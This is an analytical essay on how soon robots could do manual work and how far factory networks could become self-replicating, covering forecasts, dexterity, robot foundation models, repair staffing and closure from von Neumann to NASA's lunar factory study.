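Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, wrote a series of questions with Epoch AI about what robots will be able to do, which robot counts don't measure. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected robots on general sale to be able to assemble IKEA furniture by themselves in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house in August 2032. They also gave a 60% chance that, before 2031, some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project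 to expand robot manufacturing.

Only 16 to 32 people had answered each of these questions, so a few new answers can move the result. The estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* moved from August 2030 to February 2030 in four months. Assembling a computer is a very small part of making one, because somebody else has already produced the chips.

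Larger groups have become more optimistic too. In July 2026, 112 people answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. The figure was 45% the previous October. That same month, 23 people answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Bank of America's forecast totals only about 2.9 million humanoids for all purposes over the same period.

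For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

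The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too. Perhaps "task" makes people think of work done on a computer, while "occupation" makes them think of a plumber or a nurse. A date that moves by decades when the wording changes is a weak guide to when factories will run without people. The respondents also answered in late 2023, before almost three years of further progress in AI. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

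Both questions concern what would be technically possible. Even if the researchers were right about the year, companies would still need time to build and install the machines, and some might keep employing people because they preferred to or because the law required it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of robot numbers have mostly been too low. In September 2025 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expected factories to install 575,000 robots that year and more than 700,000 in 2028. Factories installed 603,000 in 2025. The 5% error is small, but the IFR made the forecast when the year was almost three quarters over. Its new outlook implies about 750,000 installations in 2028. The IFR can also miss the end of a plateau. Its *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide* (2024) gives a figure of 541,302 installations for 2023, and the number barely changed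 in 2024 before rising in 2025.

Forecasts for humanoids have changed much more. Morgan Stanley forecast at the start of 2026 that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then raised the figure to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Goldman Sachs quadrupled its forecast for 2035 within a year, to 1.4 million in January 2024, partly because the cost of materials had fallen by 40%. Its 2026 figures for Korea imply that this forecast has hardly changed since. UBS was more accurate over a short period. *UBS examines opportunities from humanoid robots for the tech sector* (2025) reports that UBS estimated demand in 2025 at 15,000, close to the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière later arrived at.

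Forecasts for distant years have changed less, but this doesn't show that they are accurate. The Star's *Three billion humanoid robots in service worldwide by 2060?* (2025) describes an earlier Bank of America forecast that annual sales of humanoid robots would reach a million by 2030. The bank has since raised that forecast by 20% but still predicts three billion robots in service by 2060. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 against sales yet, and analysts have little reason to revise it when new quarterly figures come out.

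Company targets call for more caution than the forecasts do. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but its factory makes at most 500. Forecasters have also been less impressed by Tesla than by its Chinese rivals. In September 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) was 95% for China by the end of 2025, while the forecast on a similar question was 8% for Tesla by the end of 2027. To meet Metaculus' threshold, Tesla needed to build only 1,000 humanoids of the same model, but they had to walk, pick things up and carry them without a person controlling them.

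## Can robots do the manual work that people do?

Cotra and Lee debate whether today's humanoids do so little useful work because of bad hardware or bad software. Cotra leans towards software. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, especially the hands. If software is the problem, a breakthrough in AI could make thousands of robots useful at once, because existing robots can get new software within days. Fixing the hardware would take longer, because engineers would have to develop better hands, motors and batteries, and factories would have to build them.

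### Simple hardware under good control

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate machines. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. Doing every remote job would also require real-time control and the ability to keep learning. A system with those skills would need only actuators to do physical work.

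Binder thinks actuators good enough for manual work have existed for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines with human operators did more varied work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery with remote-controlled machines. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

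These examples show that skilled work doesn't always require a sophisticated hand, but they don't show that a hook is enough for every job. A welder with one hook may have a good hand on the other arm, and the operator of a remote manipulator has spent a lifetime learning how objects behave when handled. An AI system would have to get that knowledge some other way.

It is also uncertain whether AI systems that do remote work well will be able to do manual work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, gives several reasons why AI systems have done so well at programming. Code is text, which the models handle directly. Automatic tests quickly show whether a program works, the internet has many examples, and failed attempts are easy to undo. Robots have much less of each advantage. Performance drops even when an AI system has to click around a screen instead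 of writing code. The review cites a finding that the tasks it can complete this way are 40 to 100 times shorter, though they are getting longer at a similar rate. Reaction time is another difficulty, because people correct their grip within tens of milliseconds, while large general models take seconds or tens of seconds to make each decision.

Binder could answer that a system that struggles with a screen can't yet do *all* remote work, and that a smaller, faster model could handle the reflexes, as one already does in many robots. His premise may well be right, but it describes a later stage than the one at which AI can write most software.

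The engineer Eric Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that most production doesn't need humanlike robots. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. A company could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make the whole product, or a line of 1,000 simple machines that each perform one motion. If the robots and machines moved at the same speed, both setups would make products at the same rate. But if a simple machine cost a hundredth as much as a robot and moved ten times as fast, the line would produce 1,000 times as much for the same money. A single humanlike hand cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training.

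Drexler accepts that some jobs, such as assembling a one-off machine, require humanlike adaptability. He considers them the least important part of automation because they are rare. That is reasonable if the aim is cheap products, but a plant without people would still need something that could do them.

### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks started building humanoid robots in 1992 and thinks current humanoids will not learn to use their hands as people do. He isn't neutral, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has to persuade investors who prefer humanoids. But his argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) rests on evidence that anyone can check.

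In a video from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, and she takes four times as long. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn the next one the right way round. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and the muscles have their own sensors for stretch and force. Brooks says nobody has built touch sensing of the necessary quality, even in a laboratory.

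He also thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. AI systems learned to recognise speech from recordings and to label images from photographs. Engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture, store and transmit sound and pictures so that people elsewhere could make sense of them. There is no such tradition for touch, and nobody can record everything a hand feels and play it back. Yet in 2025 two American makers of humanoids, Figure and Tesla, were planning to train their robots on videos of people at work, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

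Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that factory workers constantly do things she couldn't, such as finding the right object by feel in a space they can't see into. Another reader suggested that robots could make up for poor touch with infrared, ultrasound or other sensors. Brooks said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, which makes his claim much narrower than his title suggests.

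A third reader compared touch to language. Language models mastered language using text alone, although sceptics had argued that a machine would need to experience the things that words refer to. Robots might likewise become dexterous using video alone. But the same reader noted that language models had an internet's worth of text to learn from. Robot data are much scarcer, and data on touch are scarcer still. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a dataset that took 50 people a year to collect and contains about 350 hours of robot activity.

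The match test is also less discouraging than it seems, because the woman did eventually light the match. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for all 168 hours of the week would do as much as a person does in 42 hours. That speed would be good enough for many jobs, but not for catching a part as it slips. But the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand, so a robot with no sense of touch might do much worse.

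In his January 2026 review of his predictions, Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly. He also expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels, simple grippers and extra sensors. This view is closer to Binder and Drexler's than it sounds, because Brooks is criticizing the plan to put humanoids into unchanged human jobs, while Binder expects companies to redesign the jobs, for example by mounting tools directly on robotic arms. Much then depends on how many jobs in mines, fabs and power grids companies could redesign, and how quickly.

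### Durability and the last 1%

Even a robot with perfect hands might not be worth buying. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and that a cut finger heals. A humanoid prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. For most tasks, he says, a cheaper and tougher robot can already do 90% of the work if somebody brings it a box of parts. He therefore expects robots and people to keep working together for a long time.

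Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose wheeled, box-shaped robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. When Lee saw one at a university, six years before the debate, it worked so well that he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are repairs, human help and thin profit margins. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one who loads the food, a remote operator who can take over, and the customer who takes the food out. Counting the customer is a little unfair, because customers also have to take their food from human couriers.

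Lee's other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. He says that its software could already handle 99% of cases ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. In another 2026 post he describes the people who support the cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff tell confused cars what to do, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open.

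The average amount of human help can be misleading because an operator that needs only a few helpers on a normal day may suddenly need many more. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm that this was safe. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

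Waymo's experience also gives some support to the other side, since the company did get from 99% to a working service, though it took years. Cotra thinks the main obstacle for self-driving cars was the AI. Unlike cars, though, robot hands are not mature hardware.

Binder argues that rapid growth would be possible even if robots couldn't do a few of the tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, he thinks, somebody would probably have automated the rest. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the freed workers could learn the remaining jobs and move to where those jobs were. Production would also still depend on people until the last tasks were automated.

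### Robot foundation models in unfamiliar places

Until recently, engineers usually trained a separate model for each robot task. A *robot foundation model* is a single model that learns many tasks, often for several kinds of robot body. It typically takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, admitted in April 2025 that even impressive robot demonstrations usually worked only in the environment their designers had in mind. It described its new foundation model, π0.5, as "far from perfect".

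A year later, the company presented a successor in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The training data included failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones. The developers labelled each attempt with its speed, its quality on a scale of one to five, and any mistakes, so that the model could learn from bad examples without copying them. They report that π0.7 can operate an espresso machine, peel vegetables and fold boxes without extra training for each task. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot for which it had no laundry data, and did as well as expert human operators making their first attempts with that robot.

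The T-shirt result helps separate the quality of a robot's control from the quality of its body, because the model and the operators controlled the same machine. The model matched the operators, so its control was no longer obviously the weak point. A person folding the shirt by hand would still have had a better body and a sense of touch. But the operators would probably have improved with practice, and folding a T-shirt is an easy test. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, notes that it needs little force and precision of only one to three centimetres.

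Another result suggests that a robot's failures can come entirely from its AI, or at least from the instructions the AI is given. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* (2026), a researcher recalls an early attempt to get a robot to use an air fryer, which succeeded 5% of the time. After she spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task, the same hardware succeeded 95% of the time. This is an anecdote from the developer, but the robot's hands are unlikely to have caused the original failures.

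Published success rates are less impressive. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) and *WLA³* (2026) report results on real robots, and *X2Real* (2026) reports results on simulated ones. All three sets come from the models' own developers.

| Test | Conditions like those in training | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *RhinoVLA Technical Report*, harder real-robot tasks | 58% | 24% |
| *RhinoVLA Technical Report*, folding towels | 67% | 43% |
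| *X2Real*, simulated table-top tasks | 54% | 34% |
| *WLA³*, six real-robot tasks | – | 82% |

The changes were modest. The WLA³ testers varied the lighting, the background and the position of the objects, but the model had already learned from demonstrations of the same six tasks. The RhinoVLA team changed the workspace, the placement of objects or the individual robot. None of this is as demanding as finding a leak in an unfamiliar power station. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which includes over 700 real trials for each of three tasks, also describes robot models as still struggling in ordinary surroundings.

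General AI models have recently begun to control robots as well, which is a more direct test of Binder's premise. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 22% on a robot benchmark called RoboDojo, where a previous-generation model scored less than 1%. On another benchmark, specialised robot models' scores had fallen from over 90% to around 50% when testers changed the conditions. A system built on a general model reached 94% on the changed version within weeks of Astra's release. Since these gains came from better control, they suggest that the AI controlling robots had been limiting what they could do.

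The same review gives reasons for caution. Many of these tests pause the simulated world while the model computes. In RoboDojo, by one estimate, a robot's commanded movements last 8 to 76 seconds, while the computation takes 55 minutes on average. Simulators also reproduce contact and friction imperfectly, so they are a poor way to settle the argument about touch. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran a test on a real robot, the robot took about 100 times as long as a person would, and most of that time was spent on computation. Faster models could fix the delay without any change to the robot.

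### Robots in factories and warehouses

A robot that succeeds in a laboratory may still be no use to a factory, which needs it to do the same job all day for years. Robots with simple hands can do this. Brooks writes that a Sawyer, a legless robot from his former company, stopped work at an Oregon factory in late 2025 after running for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break.

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids, by contrast, had not demonstrated any practical work, that their batteries lasted minutes rather than hours, and that they needed human help to get up after a fall. He also said that a person remotely controlled the robot in every live demonstration of handling objects, even though the companies' videos showed robots working by themselves. Some humanoid makers were also unenthusiastic. Agility's chief technology officer told the Wall Street Journal that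 his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

Five months later, Nvidia reported that Foxconn was using wheeled humanoids. This suggests that Brooks's verdict may already be out of date for some factories, but the evidence is weak because the report gives no figures for hours worked or human interventions.

Walking humanoids can also injure people who work near them. They put a lot of energy into their legs to balance, and if they fall, a metal limb can hit somebody hard. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so Brooks estimates that its movements involve at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one. A reader who appears to work for Agility replied that factories can keep humanoids in a separate area, as they do with many industrial robots. In a plant without people, a fall could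 still damage the robot.

Commercial robots that run on foundation models also still rely on human help. One of Physical Intelligence's partners reports that each new model has increased the success rate and speed of the robots it supplies to customers, which means less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". The robots may be autonomous most of the time, but a success rate that includes tasks completed with the team's help shouldn't count as evidence that they can work alone.

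Robot hands may be becoming more durable. In Koetsier's *Robots won’t do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt*, Liphardt, who runs the robotics company OpenMind, claims that hands have only just gone from dozens of hours between failures to thousands. If he is right, a hand that used to break every couple of days might now last for months. However, he has a company to promote, and the figure means little unless we know what the hands were doing, because tightening bolts puts more strain on a gearbox than waving does.

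### How many repairers would a fleet need?

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots that each do 500 operations an hour. Once every 1,000 operations, or every two hours of running, each robot has a fault that it can't clear by itself. Suppose also that a repairer is always free and takes 30 minutes to fix the fault, including the walk to the robot.

Each robot then runs for two hours, stops for a half-hour repair and starts again. A fifth of the fleet is under repair at any moment, so the company needs 2,000 repairers on duty. In general, if a robot runs for *T* hours between failures and a repair takes *r* hours, a fleet of *N* robots keeps *N* × *r*/(*T* + *r*) repairers busy.

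| Failures | Repairers on duty, 6-minute repairs | Repairers on duty, 30-minute repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 operations | 476 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 244 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 25 |

A week has 168 hours, so filling one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. To keep 2,000 repairers on duty, the company would have to employ 8,400. The fleet might still be a good investment. If each running robot does the work of one person, the 8,000 running at any moment replace 33,600 workers. The company would then have cut its workforce by three quarters, but it still couldn't run without the 8,400 repairers.

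Today's robot models are a long way from one failure in 1,000. Even a 95% success rate means one failure in 20 attempts. Many of these failures wouldn't require a repairer, because the robot could try again, but it would have to detect them first. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, AI models that assess robots' work from images tend to rate it as successful when the evidence is unclear. False alarms would also be a problem. If they made a robot stop and reset in more than about 2% to 3% of cases, the resets would outweigh the benefit of detecting failures early.

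Robots could also do the repairs. With one failure in 1,000 operations and 30-minute repairs, 2,000 of the 10,000 robots would be broken at any moment, another 2,000 would be fixing them, and 6,000 would be free for other work. But if robots repaired things at a quarter of human speed, like the woman with numb fingertips, each repair would take two hours, which is also how long a robot runs between failures. Half the fleet would then be broken and the other half would be repairing it, leaving none to make anything.

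## Machines that make machines: the idea of closure

Even robots dexterous enough to repair one another depend on people if people make their spare parts. The *closure* of a production system is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply itself. A system with full closure could maintain itself and build a copy of itself from ore and sunlight.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, set out three requirements.

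- *Matter closure*: the system can extract all the materials it needs and turn them into all its own parts.
- *Energy closure*: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- *Information closure*: it can direct all the work itself.

A closed system in this sense still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them without help. It also has to make enough of each part, and fast enough. A factory that can produce every type of bearing it uses, but only nine for every ten that wear out, will gradually slow down and stop.

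A system can have one kind of closure and lack another. The NASA team considered a Moon factory that people on Earth would run by remote control. Such a factory could have had matter and energy closure without information closure. A data centre running a very capable AI system might have information closure but not the other two.

Full closure is possible on a large enough scale. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, give the example of the factories of the United States. Together they can make more factories, or the existing ones would never have appeared. Although those factories are full of people, Freitas and Merkle count any system that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether machines could do the same thing alone.

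### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

Some people have argued that no machine could reproduce itself. One argument is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, the way an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that the machine would have to work from a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

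John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early electronic computers, found a way round the second argument. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he presented his theory in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts at random, throwing each one back until it finds the one specified on the tape, which it attaches to the copy it is building. When the copy's body is complete, the machine duplicates its tape, puts the duplicate into the new body and switches the copy on.

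The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. The tape therefore only has to describe the machine's body, not itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions.

Von Neumann thought this model too informal to convince a determined sceptic. He switched to an imaginary grid of squares, an idea suggested by another mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He showed mathematically that a pattern of squares could carry out any computation, build any other pattern from a given set of components, and copy itself. He died in 1957 before finishing the work, and Arthur Burks edited it for publication in 1966.

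The logical objections therefore fail, but the practical ones remain, because the machine in the sea gets finished parts of exactly the types it needs without having to make them. Von Neumann also left out fuel, planning to deal with it later. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports an estimate that a real version might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts.

Self-replicating machines differ in closure, which is how much of the copy they make rather than get ready-made from their surroundings. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. That robot and a machine that starts from bare rock are both self-replicating in some sense, but the robot has far less closure.

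### NASA's factory on the Moon

NASA became interested in self-copying machines because rockets are expensive. In 1979 one of its working groups considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon with 100 tonnes of equipment from Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that ordinary equipment would take 6,000 years, while equipment that first made copies of itself would take less than 20.

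The following summer, NASA brought scientists and engineers to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks. The organisers had quietly decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial, but Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, insisted that somebody look at it. A team of four participants sketched a factory that would grow from a "seed" of 100 tonnes and make another 100 tonnes of its own components in a year.

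The team chose both numbers as starting assumptions. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered, and it lay between the estimates of earlier studies. To see whether that mass was plausible, the team then estimated the mass of each subsystem and got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes. Most of the uncertainty came from the chemical plant, which they estimated at 15 to 76 tonnes. The lower total leaves out the equipment for making electronics, which the team put at only 3 tonnes.

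Replication would also take longer than it sounds, because the team meant a year of working time. Its growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. If each factory built its own copy, there would be 512 seeds' worth of machinery after ten working years. The report's more dramatic claim, that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years, requires all the factories to cooperate perfectly on each new copy.

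Freitas and Gilbreath's closure estimate of 90–96% comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a factory of this kind, which would make parts for large structures in space. About 4,900 of its roughly 150,000 tonnes of materials would come from Earth, mostly as components for microwave tubes. That is nearly 97% closure for the product, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the factory itself the factory could make.

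The team itself calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every chemical element in a kilogram of new machinery, if it recovered 93% of each one. The amount depended on the mix of elements in the machinery.

| Mix of elements | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Non-fuel materials that Americans used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
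| Materials that US industry used in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would provide more than 90% of the material. The last few per cent require processing much more soil because they are elements that are rare on the Moon. The most efficient solution is to design machines that don't need them, and the team's 18-element factory would need to process 66 times less soil than one built like American industry. But a factory with every element it needs may still be unable to make some parts, such as chips, even if it has plenty of silicon.

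The team proposed to approach closure in steps. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same, which the team called the fertility test. Later the robot would make other products. Then it would have to work from only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and finally from only soil and ore. The team expected the last two steps to be by far the hardest, because the robot would also have to build the machines that make the parts, and then the machines that make the materials. Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and his successors did not fund the plan.

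### Vitamin parts and printers that print themselves

Engineers use the term *vitamin parts* for parts that a system has to import, by analogy with vitamin C, which the human body needs but can't make. Typical vitamin parts are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and very hard to make.

The RepRap project, the best-known attempt to build a self-copying machine, relied from the start on "vitamins", parts that the machine doesn't make itself. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, founded the project to develop a cheap 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. The printer melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers. According to the project's website, Bowyer decided early on not to struggle to make screws and electric motors, because anyone could buy them cheaply.

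He also left assembly to people. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, compare the arrangement to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar. The printer makes accurate parts, which people couldn't keep doing by hand all day, but it needs people's dexterity to assemble them. In return, people get a machine that prints other useful things. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 4,500 of the printers were built in two and a half years.

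Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, describes building a working copy of the machine from a set of printed parts. The copy then printed one of its own parts. Printed parts made up 48% of the total, not counting fasteners. Sells thought a redesign could soon raise this to 67%, and that three new print heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could eventually raise it to 94%. The rest included motors, heating elements, cable and some of the electronics. The RepRap project's website has since given a figure of 70%, with plans to print circuits but not chips.

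These percentages are based on the number of parts. The first model had a frame of threaded steel rods, so its closure by weight was probably lower than 48%. Counting the plastic filament as an import lowers it further, though Jones and colleagues suggest that an owner could make some filament from a small starch crop.

The printers did spread, but mostly not by copying themselves. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), by an early enthusiast, says that hardly any owners printed another printer, because a mass-produced one cost much less. This suggests that companies on Earth will rarely pursue closure for its own sake, though the price difference wouldn't matter to a system with no ordinary factories to buy from.

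### What 4 tonnes of imports a year allow

Suppose a complex of factories can make 96% of its own mass and has to import the other 4% as vitamin parts. If suppliers send 4 tonnes of these parts a year, the complex can add at most 4 ÷ 0.04 = 100 tonnes of machinery a year, no matter how many robots and furnaces it has. In general, a system with closure *c* that receives *m* tonnes of imports a year can add at most *m*/(1 − *c*) tonnes a year.

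The table compares two complexes that each start with 100 tonnes of machinery and could double it every year if they had all the vitamins they needed.

| Year | Machinery, unlimited imports | Imports needed that year | Machinery, 4 tonnes of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 t | – | 100 t |
| 1 | 200 t | 4 t | 200 t |
| 2 | 400 t | 8 t | 300 t |
| 5 | 3,200 t | 64 t | 600 t |
| 10 | 102,400 t | 2,048 t | 1,100 t |

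If imports are fixed, the complex's growth changes from exponential to linear after the first year. Higher closure makes this growth faster, but it remains linear. The complex could add 400 tonnes a year at 99% closure and 4,000 at 99.9%. Exponential growth can continue only if closure is complete or suppliers expand as fast as the complex does.

Wear tightens the limit. If the machinery lasts 20 years and replacements also contain 4% imports, growth stops at 2,000 tonnes, because 100 tonnes then wear out every year and replacing them uses up all the imports.

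A stockpile would help for a while. 1,000 tonnes of vitamin parts is enough for 25,000 tonnes of machinery, so a complex that started with 100 tonnes could double almost eight times before the parts ran out. An observer in the seventh year would see rapid exponential growth and might conclude that the complex no longer needed anyone.

Measuring closure by mass can also make the remaining problem look small. Mass is a sensible measure on the Moon, because 96% closure cuts the load rockets have to carry by a factor of 25. On Earth, transport is cheap, and what matters is who can make the missing 4%. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's point that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, and they put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1. Chips are therefore usually the first item on a list of vitamins, and making them might take more industry than making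 everything else in the complex.

### How small could a closed network be?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow once AI can do human work, warns against taking the phrase "self-replicating robots" literally. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself. The replicator would more likely be a set of factories containing many kinds of machines that make parts for one another, so that the whole set can reproduce itself.

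Each gap in closure tends to open new ones. A robot needs gearboxes, so the designers add a machine that cuts gears. That machine needs hard steel, so they add a furnace, and the furnace needs a lining that can withstand the heat. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends only if each part on the list adds, on average, less than one new part. If each adds 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. If each adds 0.9, it grows to 10,000, and if each adds one or more, it never stops growing. The list for the economy as a whole must be finite, because a finite number of machines makes all existing machines.

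Freitas and Gilbreath wrote in 1982 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown. Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, begun in 1918, shows how large a plant can be even for the easier task of making cars. It covered 1,100 acres, had a hundred miles of internal railway and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly full closure in making cars, but full closure in building copies of the plant itself would have been much harder.

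Designers of space factories have proposed far smaller systems. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar installation that could copy its main equipment in 90 days. That equipment was a chemical plant, a machine shop and an electric launcher, and the estimate left out some of what they needed. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years. The first machines, which people would control from Earth, could copy only part of themselves. Each generation would make a larger share of the next until closure was complete. By then the industry would have between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment, a range that suggests how uncertain the estimate is.

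Simpler designs would make the network smaller. Robots could use hydraulic joints, for instance, which waste energy but need fewer precision gearboxes. Some equipment is hard to shrink, though. The NASA team estimated that its type of chemical plant could not be made much lighter than a tonne without a redesign. And if AI is going to run the network, it will still need chips.

### Microscopic machines and living things

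Another way to shorten the list of parts is to build with molecules. Carbon atoms are interchangeable for most purposes, so a machine that assembled things atom by atom would need very few kinds of component. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a molecular assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed might have at most about 100 types of part, while a modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000.

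Small machines could also be fast. They have more surface for their volume, so they can take in material more quickly relative to their mass. Freitas and Merkle consider a molecular arm, designed by Eric Drexler, that would consist of about four million atoms and place a million atoms a second, so it would handle its own mass in about four seconds. By comparison, they estimate that a chip-making machine takes 24 days to produce its own mass in chips.

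This comparison makes the arm look better than it should, because the arm exists only as a design. Building a second arm would also take energy, control and a supply of the right molecules, in addition to handling four million atoms. The Merkle–Freitas assembler would take in acetylene and one type of vitamin molecule, and a chemical plant would have to make both. Like von Neumann's machine, it would depend on a ready supply of parts that it did not make itself.

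Living things show that microscopic replicators are possible. Forethought uses organisms' doubling times to estimate how fast machines could ultimately multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build an industry. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought concludes that the number of robots and other machines could eventually double in days or weeks. It presents this as a physical limit and expects the first doublings to take far longer. It calls the note rough and says it has limited confidence in its conclusions.

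The analogy shows that no law of nature forbids complicated, mobile replicators from doubling that quickly. But rats don't have much closure. Jones and colleagues point out that almost every species depends on others, and they use this to defend a printer that depends on people. Rats in a full barn can double in six weeks because the wheat they eat has already spent months growing. Once they have eaten it, their numbers depend on the next harvest, much as the factory complex depends on its 4 tonnes of vitamins.

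Rats also make only more rats, while an industrial replicator would have to make turbines, furnaces and everything else in a modern economy. Forethought recognises this difficulty and suggests that simple machines could multiply first and then switch to building more complex ones, guided either by something like instinct or by instructions from AI. Nobody has demonstrated that switch, which would require most of the engineering.

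Forethought also checks its answer by extrapolating from industries in which costs fall as production grows. It assumes that humanoid production could rise a billionfold before energy ran short, and asks how much faster robots could be built by then. Depending on the industry used as a model, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, which suggests that the method is unreliable over such a long extrapolation.

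Current manufacturing methods would rule out such speeds. A wafer spends about 12 weeks in a fab. If the machine population doubled every week and each machine needed the same number of chips, fabs would have to start 4,096 (2¹²) wafers for every one they finished. Forethought could fairly answer that it is describing the limits of technology, when chips might be made in a different way. In that case, the estimate depends on inventions that nobody can yet describe, and the comparison with a rat provides little evidence about them.

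## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

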